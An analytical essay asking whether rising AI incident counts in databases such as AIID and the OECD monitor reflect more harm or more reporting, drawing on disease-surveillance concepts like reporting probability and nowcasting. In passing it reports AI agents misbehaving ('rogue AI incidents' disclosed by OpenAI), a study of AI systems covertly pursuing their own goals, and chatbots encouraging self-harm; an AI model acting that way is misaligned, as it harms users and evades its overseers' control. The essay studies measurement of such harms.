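# Do rising AI incident counts show more harm or more reporting? A comparison with passive disease surveillance

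## How events become counts in disease surveillance and AI incident databases

An AI incident database is a public collection of cases in which an artificial intelligence system harmed someone or nearly did. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). Human editors have built AIID since 2020 from submitted reports, mostly news articles. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs AIM and uses language models to sort clusters of news articles.

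Counts in both databases have risen fast. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey of the field, puts the AIID count at 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025, though totals for past years keep changing as editors add older cases. The yearly count stayed below 100 until 2022. AIM's counts are higher because it draws on more news in more languages. It recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, its highest monthly count up to then, and its six-month average was 326 a month.

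Many readers take such figures as a measure of growing danger. The trade magazine Voice&Data (2026), reporting on a Cybernews analysis of AIID, concluded that safeguards had struggled to keep up with misuse. Zero Hedge's *AI Content 'Incidents' Skyrocket* presents a tenfold rise in AIM's monthly figures since early 2020 as a growing threat. Booth (2026) opens the TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* more mildly, saying that AI's potential to cause harm has become clearer.

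Database maintainers are more cautious. Daniel Atherton, an AIID editor, told Booth that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. In the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) ask researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates unless they have a defensible measure of exposure to use as the denominator. The OECD notes on the front page of its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

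Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), which republishes the AIID series, includes another common caution, that the true number of incidents is probably higher than the recorded number. This is very likely right, but an undercount distorts the trend only if its size changes over time. Public health agencies have long dealt with this problem because they too depend on other people to send in reports.

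### Passive and active surveillance

*Passive surveillance* means counting the cases that others report, by choice or because the law requires it, without looking for more. In *active surveillance*, the health authority regularly contacts the people who report, or searches records for cases. *Infectious disease surveillance system descriptors* (Beauté, Ciancio and Panagiotopoulos, 2020) distinguishes both from active case-finding, in which health workers look for patients, for instance by tracing the contacts of someone with tuberculosis. An agency that regularly contacts doctors for reports can still miss people who never saw a doctor.

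Passive surveillance systems miss many cases. *Laboratory-based surveillance in Latin America* (Nieto Guevara and Guzman-Holst, 2021) cites an estimate that health departments may hear of only 10–25% of the cases of common diseases in their communities. The *recorded count* is the number of events that reach the database, as distinct from the number that happened. An event's *reporting probability* is the chance that it is recorded. A *surveillance artefact* is a change in the recorded count caused by a change in detection, reporting, timing or definition, without a matching change in the number of events.

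### From infection to national count

Several steps lie between an infection and the national statistics, and cases drop out at each of them. The infected person has to either develop symptoms or be tested while feeling well. In 2017 the United Kingdom accounted for more than half of all chlamydia cases reported in the European Economic Area. Beauté and colleagues think this was probably because England had been screening 15- to 24-year-olds for ten years.

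A person with symptoms then has to seek care, and people with mild symptoms often don't, so hospital figures overrepresent severe cases. At one children's hospital in Bangkok, more than half of the dengue cases were the severe haemorrhagic form, which is probably far above its true share.

Next, a clinician has to order a test and the laboratory has to find the pathogen. The laboratory may miss it if the patient has already taken antibiotics or the sample was poorly collected. The diagnosis then has to meet the *case definition*, the written criteria for counting an event. Some systems include only confirmed cases, while others also include probable and possible ones. Finally, the clinician or the laboratory has to send the report.

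Nieto Guevara and Guzman-Holst, who work for the vaccine maker GSK, estimated what share of cases is reported through SIREVA, a passive network of laboratories that tracks pneumococcal disease in Latin America. They started with published rates for the Americas of 12 cases of pneumococcal meningitis and 15 of sepsis or bacteraemia a year per 100,000 children under five. They multiplied these rates by each country's population under five, cut the result by 63% to allow for vaccination, and compared it with the number of bacterial samples in the SIREVA reports. Depending on the year, the laboratories reported between 43% and 83% of the expected cases in Chile and between 1.4% and 3.5% in Mexico.

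The expected numbers are rough because one regional rate stands in for six countries and the allowance for vaccination comes from Sweden. Beauté and colleagues point out that nobody can work out under-reporting from surveillance data alone. The researchers could do this calculation only because they had an incidence rate and a population from outside the surveillance system.

A system that catches 3% of cases can still show whether a disease is spreading, provided that it catches 3% every year. According to Nieto Guevara and Guzman-Holst, this requires hospital admission rates, care-seeking and surveillance methods to stay stable. They also describe an Italian study of a system that changed between 2007 and 2016, as the authorities trained specialists, ran awareness campaigns and adopted a more sensitive laboratory diagnosis. Over those years, the number of cases of invasive meningococcal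 disease in the national surveillance system rose from 57% of the number in hospital records to 92%.

That improvement would have raised the recorded count by 61% even if the number of hospital patients had not changed. For invasive *Haemophilus influenzae* disease, the proportion rose from 35% to 87%, enough to multiply the recorded count by two and a half.

### From AI incident to database entry

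Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, apply epidemiological reasoning to AI incidents and describe the route into a public database as a funnel with six filters. The table pairs each filter with its nearest equivalent in disease surveillance.

| Disease surveillance | AI incident database |
|---|---|
| The infection causes symptoms, or screening finds it | Detection: the harm occurs and someone could notice it |
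| A clinician tests and diagnoses | Attribution: someone recognises the harm as an AI failure |
| The clinic or laboratory keeps the result | Recording: a record comes into being and survives |
| The doctor or laboratory sends a report | Disclosure: the record reaches someone who reports it |
| The health authority receives the report | Capture: the database picks up the report |
| The case meets the case definition | Scope: the report fits the database's definition |

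Some stages correspond only loosely. The table has no separate row for seeking care, because a person harmed by an AI system may complain before anyone suspects that AI was involved, long afterwards, or never.

Some incidents pass all six filters easily, as when a chatbot in the United States gives a shocking answer, screenshots spread on social media and the company issues a statement. At the other extreme, Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No single applicant can afford to sue and no journalist takes an interest. The lender replaces the model, and nobody ever identifies the pattern.

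Companies can have records of very large numbers of AI incidents before any reach the public, as two figures from September 2026 suggest. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relayed an Axios report of at least tens of thousands of incidents involving AI agents, at OpenAI and elsewhere. That month, the incident numbers on the AI Incident Database (AIID) page *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* had reached only 1,697. The two figures are not comparable, since most of the agent incidents are not known to have caused real-world harm and many would fail AIID's definition.

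AIID depends on people to submit incidents. When Mengesha and colleagues examined it, it had received 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors come across an article about an incident and submit it, and some also set up keyword alerts or run searches. The editors also look for incidents themselves. Atherton (2026) notes in *AI Incident Roundup* that some of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 came from systematic collection of older cases.

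An editor then applies Atherton and McGregor's five-question test. It requires a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or credible near harm, and at least one source that supports the essentials. To judge the causal role, editors ask whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. Near harm requires an outside intervention. An event qualifies if a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer with a cloned voice, but usually not if a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down. Later articles, lawsuits and official findings about the same event go into the existing entry as further reports, so the AIID counts events, as its editors define them, rather than news articles.

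AIM draws its entries from news articles. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The OECD takes the events with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where an AI system has led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The models then classify each article in the same way, and if the article labels differ from the event's label, the majority label applies. Finally, AIM compares each new event with similar existing ones and merges those that match, although articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to enter as a separate event. The OECD gives two figures for the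 number of incidents and hazards this produces, around 10 a day in one place and an average of 30 a day in another.

In disease surveillance terms, AIID is mostly passive, with some active searching by its editors and contributors. AIM is harder to classify because its software searches every day, as in active surveillance, but covers only news articles. The OECD does not ask hospitals, banks or AI companies about incidents. AIM therefore misses any harm that no journalist wrote about, just as a hospital has no record of a patient who stayed at home.

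### Where the comparison is weak

Disease surveillance usually includes a laboratory test, which can be wrong but does not depend on how newspapers cover the disease. For an AI incident, the equivalent step is for an editor or a language model to judge what a source describes. On the AI Incident Database site, the maintainers contrast their position with that of aviation, which has clear definitions, and call their own criteria adaptive, meaning that they add rules as new kinds of case arrive.

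Most people who learn of an AI incident also have no duty to report it. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, list companies, users, victims and anyone else who knows of an incident as possible reporters, but the law binds few of them. The EU's AI Act requires providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, and providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, to report serious incidents to authorities, who need not publish them. California's SB 53 and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act cover only a few frontier developers and the most serious events, and they don't require public disclosure either. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with AI-specific incident reporting, mandatory or voluntary. Some disease surveillance systems are also voluntary, as SIREVA largely is, so the difference from medicine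 is one of degree.

AI incident counts also usually lack a denominator. Epidemiologists can divide cases by the number of residents and publish a rate per 100,000, but for most AI harms the number of people using a system, or of decisions it makes, is unavailable or a company secret. This rules out the check that Nieto Guevara and Guzman-Holst ran on SIREVA, which needed both a population and an independent incidence rate.

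The most serious weakness of the headline totals is probably that they combine many different kinds of event. The OECD monitor's entries for 1 and 2 December 2026 included a Dutch company's €155 million lawsuit over the data used to train ChatGPT, an AI-assisted breach of Canadian government networks, and a fake photograph that started dating rumours about two South Korean actors. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, which a research team applies to AIID, has 13 categories of harm. A yearly total of AI incidents is therefore closer to a count of all illnesses that made the news than to a count of measles cases.

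Different kinds of incident also follow different trends. Booth found that AIID reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of malicious use had grown eightfold since 2022. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) divides AIM's material into 14 themes, some with a growing share of the coverage and others with a shrinking one.

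It can also be unclear what counts as one AI incident, whereas one patient with measles is normally one case. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could count the scandal as one incident or as one incident per family.

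### Three factors in one count

Mengesha and colleagues name three things that a raw incident count mixes together: how much people use AI systems, how often that use causes harm, and how likely anyone is to observe and report the harm. Written as an identity:

recorded count = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability

*Exposure* is the amount of opportunity for harm, such as miles driven, conversations held or people using a system. The *harm rate* is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure. If people hold 10 million conversations with a chatbot and one in 100,000 ends in harm, there are 100 harmful events. With a reporting probability of 5%, five of them reach the database.

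Because the factors multiply, their growth rates add once they are on a logarithmic scale. Writing C for the recorded count, E for exposure, h for the harm rate and p for the reporting probability, with 1 and 2 for two successive years:

ln(C₂/C₁) = ln(E₂/E₁) + ln(h₂/h₁) + ln(p₂/p₁)

If the reporting probability is the same in both years, p₂/p₁ is 1, its logarithm is zero and the last term drops out. The recorded count then grows at the same rate as the number of harmful events, however small p is. Suppose AIID records 2% of all incidents. Its 233 entries for 2024 would represent 11,650 events, and its 362 for 2025 would represent 18,100. At 20%, the figures would be 1,165 and 1,810, but the growth would still be 55%. If AIID instead recorded 2% in 2024 and 3.1% in 2025, the number of events would be nearly the same in both years, and almost all of the increase in entries would be a surveillance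 artefact.

The ratio of 362 to 233 is 1.55, and its logarithm is 0.44. If exposure tripled and reporting held steady, exposure contributed 1.10 to the logarithm, so the harm rate must have contributed −0.66, falling to 0.52 of its earlier level. If exposure and the harm rate both held steady, the reporting probability rose by 55%. The table gives these two cases and two others, and all four fit the AIID figures equally well.

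| Exposure | Harm rate | Reporting probability | Number of harmful events |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 3 | × 0.52 | unchanged | × 1.55 |
| unchanged | unchanged | × 1.55 | unchanged |
| unchanged | × 1.55 | unchanged | × 1.55 |
| × 2 | × 0.65 | × 1.2 | × 1.29 |

None of these is clearly implausible. Exposure can triple in a year, at least for some uses. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that conversations in which Americans sought support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025.

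Small gains at each filter in the funnel could raise reporting by 55% within a year, even though Italy's meningococcal reporting took nine years to improve by 61%. The reporting probability is the product of the chances of passing each filter, so the gains compound. If each of the six chances grew by 7.6%, say from 50% to just under 54%, the recorded count would rise by 55% with no increase in harm.

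The average reporting probability can also rise when no filter has changed, because the count combines kinds of harm that have different chances of being recorded. In an invented example, deepfake scams have a 10% chance of reaching the database and unfair credit decisions have a 1% chance. With 1,000 events of each kind, the database records 110. If the next year brings 1,500 scams and 500 unfair decisions, it records 155. The recorded count has risen by 41%, although the total number of events is still 2,000 and the reporting probability for each kind is the same.

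Nobody can tell from the counts alone which row of the table describes 2025, because there is one equation with three unknown factors. Knowing how the reporting probability changed would be enough to tell whether the number of harmful events rose. To tell whether AI systems became more dangerous to use, one would also need to know how exposure changed. The two answers can differ, as in the table's first row, where harmful events increase by 55% while the average use of AI becomes about half as dangerous.

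## Awareness and search effort

The reporting probability rises when people look harder for cases. In medicine, alarming news about an outbreak can have this effect within weeks. People with a cough see a doctor instead of waiting for it to pass, doctors order tests they would normally skip, and clinics take more care to send in their results. The recorded count then goes up even if the number of infections stays the same.

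The number of recorded legionellosis cases depends on how often doctors test for it. The bacterium *Legionella* mostly causes Legionnaires' disease, a pneumonia that doctors can easily mistake for others unless they test for it. *Legionellosis on the rise* (Moffa, Rock and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 18 articles on why US cases have increased. One of these covered adults with pneumonia in 177 hospitals. In the Northeast, doctors tested about 30% of such patients for *Legionella* in 2010 and about 40% in 2015, while the share of positive tests nationwide stayed at around 1.5%. At those rates, 1,000 pneumonia patients would yield 4.5 recorded cases in 2010 and 6 in 2015, an increase of a third because of the extra tests.

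### The legionellosis jump of 2003

From 1990 to 2002 the United States recorded an average of 1,268 cases of legionellosis a year. In 2003 it recorded 2,223, which was 75% more. That was also the year of SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome), a new and often fatal lung infection. Several researchers have suggested that SARS led doctors to look harder for the cause of each pneumonia, so they tested more patients and found more *Legionella*.

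This is plausible because most cases go unrecorded. Moffa and colleagues cite an estimate of 11.6 cases a year per 100,000 people, compared with a recorded rate of 1.2, or about 10% of the estimate. If the recorded share was the same in 2002, an increase to 18% would have produced the whole jump.

However, the reviewers call the evidence minimal. The two US studies of testing frequency that they found cover 2010 to 2017, so neither can show whether doctors ordered more tests in 2003. A quick urine test was also replacing slower methods, but its share of diagnoses grew from about 70% in 1998 to over 90% in 2011, which looks too gradual to explain a jump in a single year.

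Age-adjusted incidence has also grown by an average of 9.3% a year since 2002, rather than falling back as one might expect after a passing scare. Doctors may have kept up the habit of testing, but the largest increase came in 2016–2018, and Moffa and colleagues do not think testing or reporting can explain it. They conclude that the long rise reflects a true increase in disease. SARS may account for part of the 2003 jump, but nobody has shown how much.

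### Mpox and reporting fatigue

The World Health Organization declared mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, an international emergency on 14 August 2024. *Global mpox outbreak dynamics during and after the 2024–2026 public health emergency* (Akem, 2026) used a regression model to project the earlier trend forward and estimate any sudden change at the declaration. The reported case rate jumped by 50% worldwide (95% confidence interval 10% to 105%) and to 2.7 times its previous level in Africa (1.6 to 4.4).

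Some of this increase was probably real, since a new strain was already spreading fast. But the emergency also brought more intensive surveillance and case-finding, and doctors may have become more aware of the disease. Checking whether cases rose faster than tests would help separate real spread from increased detection, but Akem could not adjust for testing because the public data sets do not give test volumes consistently.

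Searching harder also changes the mix of cases found. In the eastern provinces of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 0.13% of the people with reported mpox died, compared with 2.12% in the rest of the country. Health workers monitored the east more intensively and probably found more of the mild cases there, which would lower the proportion of deaths. Akem therefore does not interpret the difference as a sign of a milder strain.

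Search effort can also fall. When an emergency becomes routine, doctors may test less and officials may follow up on fewer missing reports, which Akem calls surveillance fatigue. Recorded mpox cases worldwide fell from 7,405 in May 2025 to a median of 1,610 a month after the emergency ended. Akem attributes most of the fall to the natural decline after an epidemic's peak but does not rule out fatigue or reduced testing. The median number of countries reporting at least one case each month hardly changed, from 52 during the emergency to 49 afterwards, so the fall does not come from whole countries no longer reporting, though countries may still have tested fewer people.

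### News coverage of AI

Journalists detect many AI incidents, much as doctors detect cases of disease. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of AI systems that covertly pursue their own goals, argues that news-based databases favour incidents that are novel or emotive, centre on a human story, or involve serious measurable harm. The chance that a given kind of failure enters a database can therefore change with journalists' interests.

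The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed those interests considerably. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) sorted the news reports in AIID by topic. Robots and self-driving cars were prominent from 2015 to 2018. In 2023, reports about ChatGPT increased greatly, and coverage of other language models, deepfakes and image generators grew too. Some of this increase must be real, because ChatGPT could not have harmed anyone before its release.

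AIID keeps all the reports of an event in one entry, so a surge in reports is not the same as a surge in incidents. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found between 1 and 58 reports per incident. The incident count rises when more journalists cover AI because an obscure event is then more likely to get its first article.

A simple model shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that n journalists cover AI and each has an independent chance q of writing about a given event. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

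1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 2%, 20 journalists will pick up 33% of such events and 40 will pick up 55%. Doubling the number of journalists therefore doubles the expected number of articles but raises the number of recorded events by only about two thirds. Doubling it again, to 80, raises the share of events picked up to 80% and the count by a further 45%. The effect weakens as coverage becomes more complete. Attention inflates the count most for minor and obscure incidents, and has a negligible effect for events such as a fatal robotaxi crash, which the press would almost certainly have reported anyway.

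Coverage can grow faster than the number of distinct cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM's US entries for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and found 8 entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Many were duplicates or general articles about how chatbots respond to such conversations. Removing them left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025, so entries rose almost tenfold while cases tripled. We can't infer much about the true trend from four cases, and the general articles may also refer to real harm that nobody has documented as individual cases.

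Interest also moves between subjects. The OECD's February 2026 study of AIM covers 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Their shares of the coverage rise and fall, and some themes come and go. A theme's share can fall even as its number of incidents rises. For example, if a theme made up 10% of 200 monthly incidents and later 7% of 326, its count would rise from 20 to about 23. The study is therefore a poor guide to whether any particular harm became more or less common, though it is a good guide to where media attention went.

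The OECD's conference presentation *AI incidents analysis and trends* reports that the number of reported incidents has risen but has stayed stable as a share of all the AI-related events that the system detects. This could happen if journalists were writing more about AI, or if people were using AI more and harm grew in proportion to use.

The databases can also generate news. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AIID blog post from early 2026 that said deepfake-enabled fraud had become "a default business model". Four days later the Guardian ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds", although the "study" was this informal blog post. Such headlines may lead more people to look for incidents and submit them, which would raise the next count. Nobody appears to have measured how often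 this happens.

### Contributors and editors

AIID also depends on a few people to find and process the news. Its 123 named contributors sent in 84% of the submissions that Mengesha and colleagues counted, an average of 40 each. But Richards and colleagues found that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most had submitted only one. The most active submitters were current or former AIID editors. One group of forecasters who worked with the data attributed half of all reports to one person. In the slides for a May 2026 talk, AIID founder Sean McGregor credits one person, Daniel Atherton, as its editing team (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*).

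Because a few people do so much of the work, changes in one person's workload could look like trends in AI harm. If someone who supplies half of the reports doubles their output, the total rises by 50%. If they take six months off, the total for that year falls by a quarter. The number of incidents would change less than the number of reports if that person mostly adds articles to existing entries. Better tools can also raise the counts. Some contributors now use language models and Google Translate to cover sources in other languages, which lets them find incidents they would previously have missed.

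AIID's figures for 2022 may show what happens when search effort drops. In a guest post on AIID's blog, Chen and colleagues, who were students, noted that the database took in fewer reports that year. They attributed this to limited data collection rather than a true decline in incidents, but offered no evidence. If they are right, the increase in 2023 looks steeper than it should because it starts from an artificially low year, and part of the apparent ChatGPT effect would be AIID catching up on data collection.

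The clearest example of search effort comes from Kosovo. While processing reports about AI-generated media around an election there, Atherton began reading the local press and collecting earlier incidents that had received little or no attention abroad. At least 15 of the 148 incidents that AIID added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, including 14 of the 25 that Atherton grouped under political and civic influence operations. His search more than doubled the size of that group, which makes it a poor measure of political manipulation worldwide.

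The search improved AIID by preserving reports of incidents that were otherwise hard to find from outside Kosovo. Atherton rightly warns against treating the additions as a trend, and gives the same warning about the clusters of self-driving car incidents and older chatbot cases in that batch.

AIID numbers incidents in the order it adds them, so we can use Atherton's roundups to calculate how fast the database has grown. The middle row of the table follows from the numbers in the rows above and below it.

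| Period of entry | Incident numbers | New entries | Entries per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 1153–1253 | 101 | 1.10 |
| November 2025–April 2026 | 1254–1470 | 217 | 1.20 |
| May–July 2026 | 1471–1618 | 148 | 1.61 |

The first and last periods are both 92 days long, and AIID added 47% more incidents in the last one. This does not mean that AI systems caused 47% more incidents, because an incident gets its number when an editor processes it, which can be days or years after the event. Each batch therefore includes some old incidents. The Atherton roundup for the first period mentions events that surfaced late or that AIID processed long after the first reports. Several incidents involving AI agents from the end of July 2026 are not in the last batch because AIID processed them after the cut-off.

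Without the 15 Kosovo incidents, the last batch would have had 133 incidents, 32% more than the first instead of 47% more. By this rough estimate, a single search explains about a third of the increase. The true share could be smaller, because Atherton would probably have added other incidents in that time, and some of the Kosovo cases might have reached AIID anyway. Other systematic collections of older reports explain some of the rest, but the roundup does not give enough detail to say how much.

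Newer incidents also seem to have less coverage. AIID held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports when Richards and colleagues downloaded it in March 2025, or 4.9 reports per incident. By October 2025, according to Abraham and colleagues, it held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports, a gain of only about 2.3 reports for each additional incident. One would expect this if editors were searching the news more thoroughly and finding events that few outlets covered. But newer incidents have also had less time to attract follow-up articles, and the later figures are rounded, so this is only suggestive.

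### Disclosure by companies

AI companies largely decide which of their recorded incidents to publish, so a policy change can suddenly increase the public count. OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026).

If a database listed all 19 cases by the date they happened, it would show a cluster in early summer 2026. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell from the published cases alone whether its agents had behaved better in earlier months or whether the company had not published what they did. Comparisons between companies would also be misleading, because a developer that publishes its failures would look worse than one that keeps them private. The cases are still evidence of real misbehaviour, and a first disclosure may well follow a real increase. But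 researchers cannot infer the trend among unpublished cases from 19 published ones, and the tens of thousands of agent incidents in the Axios report suggest that many cases are unpublished.

An earlier disclosure by OpenAI shows how much one statement can distort a total. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIID as well as AIM for entries about chatbots and self-harm, and estimated how many harmful conversations each entry described. They found two entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide, and 12 for 2025, which described between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. Two entries accounted for almost all of that increase. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other on an assessment of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote self-harm and other harms.

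The number of entries is more informative here than the number of conversations, but deliberate searching affected it too. Six of the 12 entries for 2025 concerned individual people. Three reported safety tests in which researchers had set out to provoke harmful answers, and the other three were general accounts that combined many cases. Entries rose sixfold, from 2 to 12, but only threefold if one counts just the individual cases. Mengesha and colleagues estimate from usage data that the number of harmful conversations grew by a factor of about 1.7. This suggests that the harm increased, but by much less than either AIID figure implies.

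Fear of lawsuits discourages companies from disclosing more. McGregor (2026) explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that a company with a frank written record of the harm its AI systems cause may have to hand it over to people suing it. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about two thousand similar lawsuits were pending. McGregor says many companies collect user complaints and bug reports instead of keeping such a record, which serves some of the same purposes without the label "incident".

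Lawsuits can raise or lower the count. They give companies a reason to keep quiet, but each one also produces court documents and news articles that AIID can use. If more people sue AI companies, the number of recorded incidents may rise even while the companies disclose less. The chatbot deaths in AIID include cases that became public through families' complaints, and journalists might never have learned of some of them otherwise.

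### When attention follows harm

Attention often increases because something has gone wrong, so greater attention is not enough reason to dismiss a rising count. Journalists may be writing more about chatbots and suicide because more families have come forward, and editors may spend more time on deepfake scams because the scams have become more common. When harm and attention rise together, an analyst who adjusts for attention may also remove part of the real increase in harm.

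Abraham and colleagues studied 296 deepfake incidents in AIID from 2017 to 2025. Their regression adjusted for public attention, measured by worldwide Google searches for "deepfake", and for the availability of deepfake software, measured by its popularity on the code-sharing site GitHub. The raw counts stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. After the adjustment, the level of incidents shifted upwards in March 2022 and stayed higher for the remaining 43 months, so public attention does not fully explain the rise in this model.

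The result depends on what the two measures capture. People may search for "deepfake" because a scam has just hit the news, in which case the model removes some real harm from its estimate. GitHub popularity is partly a measure of attention. Neither measure captures how hard AIID's editors were looking, so a project to collect old deepfake cases would still appear in the results as extra risk. The adjustment makes it less likely that publicity alone explains the result, but it cannot show whether the problem is growing or people are looking harder for cases.

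Limited editorial capacity can also hide a real increase. Suppose AIID's editors can process 110 incidents a quarter, and suitable submissions rise from 110 to 200. The database still grows by 110, and 90 submissions wait in the queue. If the editors later get more help, the count jumps even though nothing in the world has changed. AIID's fairly steady pace from August 2025 to April 2026 is consistent with a team working at its limit, but also with a steady flow of submissions. Records of the queue's length over time would help distinguish between these explanations.

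Journalists can tire of covering a subject, just as health workers can tire of reporting cases during an epidemic. A local newspaper that covers a town's first voice-cloning scam probably won't cover the fiftieth. Chen and colleagues found that coverage of robot incidents dropped significantly after 2018 and interpreted this as a shift in journalistic focus. Booth described a fall in AIID's reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination in 2025, which could have the same cause or could be a real improvement.

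After a spike in reports about self-driving cars, it is hard to tell whether incident counts fell because there was less harm or less reporting. Abraham and colleagues found that AIID's counts rose sharply after fatal crashes involving a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018, then returned to normal within 6 to 12 months. They credit the industry's response, citing Uber's immediate suspension of its self-driving operations, but fading media interest would have produced much the same curve.

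Some harms may eventually become too common for incident reports to track. Mengesha and colleagues give non-consensual sexual deepfakes as an example and recommend using surveys and platform data instead. Once a harm is that widespread, a flat or falling number of news stories is weak evidence of how many people it affects.

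## Reporting delays and incomplete recent years

An incident may be added to a database months or years after it happens. Each record therefore has an *incident date*, when the event happened, and an *entry date*, when someone added it. Counts by incident date are too low for the most recent periods because some incidents from those periods have not been added yet. Statisticians call this shortfall *right truncation* because it affects the right-hand end of a chart over time.

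### The reporting triangle

Take an invented disease that infects 100 people every quarter. All of them are eventually reported to the health authority, 40 in the same quarter, 30 in the next, 20 in the one after that and 10 in the last. At the end of the fourth quarter, the authority has these reports:

| Quarter of infection | Same quarter | 1 quarter later | 2 quarters later | 3 quarters later | Count so far |
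|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 100 |
| Second | 40 | 30 | 20 | | 90 |
| Third | 40 | 30 | | | 70 |
| Fourth | 40 | | | | 40 |

Epidemiologists call this a reporting triangle, after the shape of the filled cells. The last column falls from 100 to 40, so the disease seems to be declining even though the number of infections was constant. Delay can also make growth look like decline. If infections had grown by 20% a quarter, from 100 to 173, the counts so far would be 100, 108, 101 and 69.

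Counting by entry date avoids this problem because the counts for past quarters are already complete. If there are 100 infections every quarter, the authority enters 100 reports each quarter once the system is running, some for new infections and some for older ones. But this series depends on how quickly the staff work. If they enter only 60 reports in one quarter and clear the backlog in the next, the count rises from 60 to 140, and a reader who mistakes entries for infections will think there was an outbreak.

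### Estimating the final count

*Nowcasting* means estimating the final count for a recent period from the incomplete count and the usual reporting delay. The basic formula is:

final count ≈ count so far ÷ share of reports normally in by now

In the growing epidemic, the authority has 69 reports for the fourth quarter and knows that 40% normally arrive within the quarter. Dividing 69 by 0.4 gives 173, the true number. When the share is this small, a slight error in it changes the estimate considerably. If the authority wrongly believed the share was 35%, it would estimate 197 reports, or 153 if it believed the share was 45%.

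AIDS is a well-known example of reporting delay, which could last years. In its surveillance reports of the 1990s, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that it received reports of about half of AIDS cases within three months of diagnosis and about 80% within a year. At those rates, correcting for the delay would mean doubling a count taken three months after diagnosis and raising one taken after a year by a quarter.

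The authority has to estimate the usual share from past reports, but simply dividing all same-quarter reports by all reports received so far overstates it. The triangle contains 300 reports, of which 160 arrived in the same quarter as the infection. This gives 53% instead of the true 40%, because many late reports of recent infections haven't arrived yet. With 53%, the nowcast for the fourth quarter would be 75 infections instead of 100.

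Comparing quarters after the same waiting time makes it possible to estimate how many reports are still to come. The combined count for the first three quarters grew from 120 to 210 with one more quarter of waiting, a factor of 1.75. The combined count for the first two grew from 140 to 180 with a second quarter of waiting, a factor of 1.29, and the count for the first grew from 90 to 100 with a third, a factor of 1.11. Multiplying the three factors gives 2.5, so the latest quarter, with a count of 40 so far, has an estimated final count of 100. Insurers call this method the chain ladder and use it to estimate claims that have not come in yet.

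With four quarters of data, the method cannot account for reports that take five quarters to arrive, and its estimate is right only if future reports arrive at the same pace as past ones.

### How old AIID's new entries are

Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026 lists when 144 of the 148 incidents that AIID added in those months occurred. Sorting the incidents by these dates shows what share of them were recent.

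| Incident date | Incidents | Delay before entry |
|---|---|---|
| May–July 2026 | 56 | up to 3 months |
| January–April 2026 | 35 | up to 7 months |
| 2025 | 41 | 4 to 19 months |
| 2020–2024 | 12 | 16 to 79 months |
| No date given | 4 | unknown |

Only 56 of the incidents happened in the same three months that AIID added them. Half of the dated incidents happened before 24 March, and 53 of the 144, or 37%, happened in 2025 or earlier. Two are dated 2020 and two are dated 2021, including a wrongful arrest in Maryland that followed a facial recognition match.

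The number of incidents per month also falls towards the end of the 56 recent incidents, as expected with right truncation. At the end of July, AIID had 28 incidents for May, 13 for June and 15 for July. Part of the drop is due to eight May incidents that came from the search of the Kosovo press. Without them, the May count is 20.

A published analysis by the VPN company Surfshark may have mistaken such a drop for progress. Surfshark downloaded AIID's data on 16 January 2024 and found 54 incidents in the first quarter of 2023, 33 in the second, and far fewer after that. It suggested that companies were starting to prevent such incidents, but there had been little time to report incidents from the last months of 2023.

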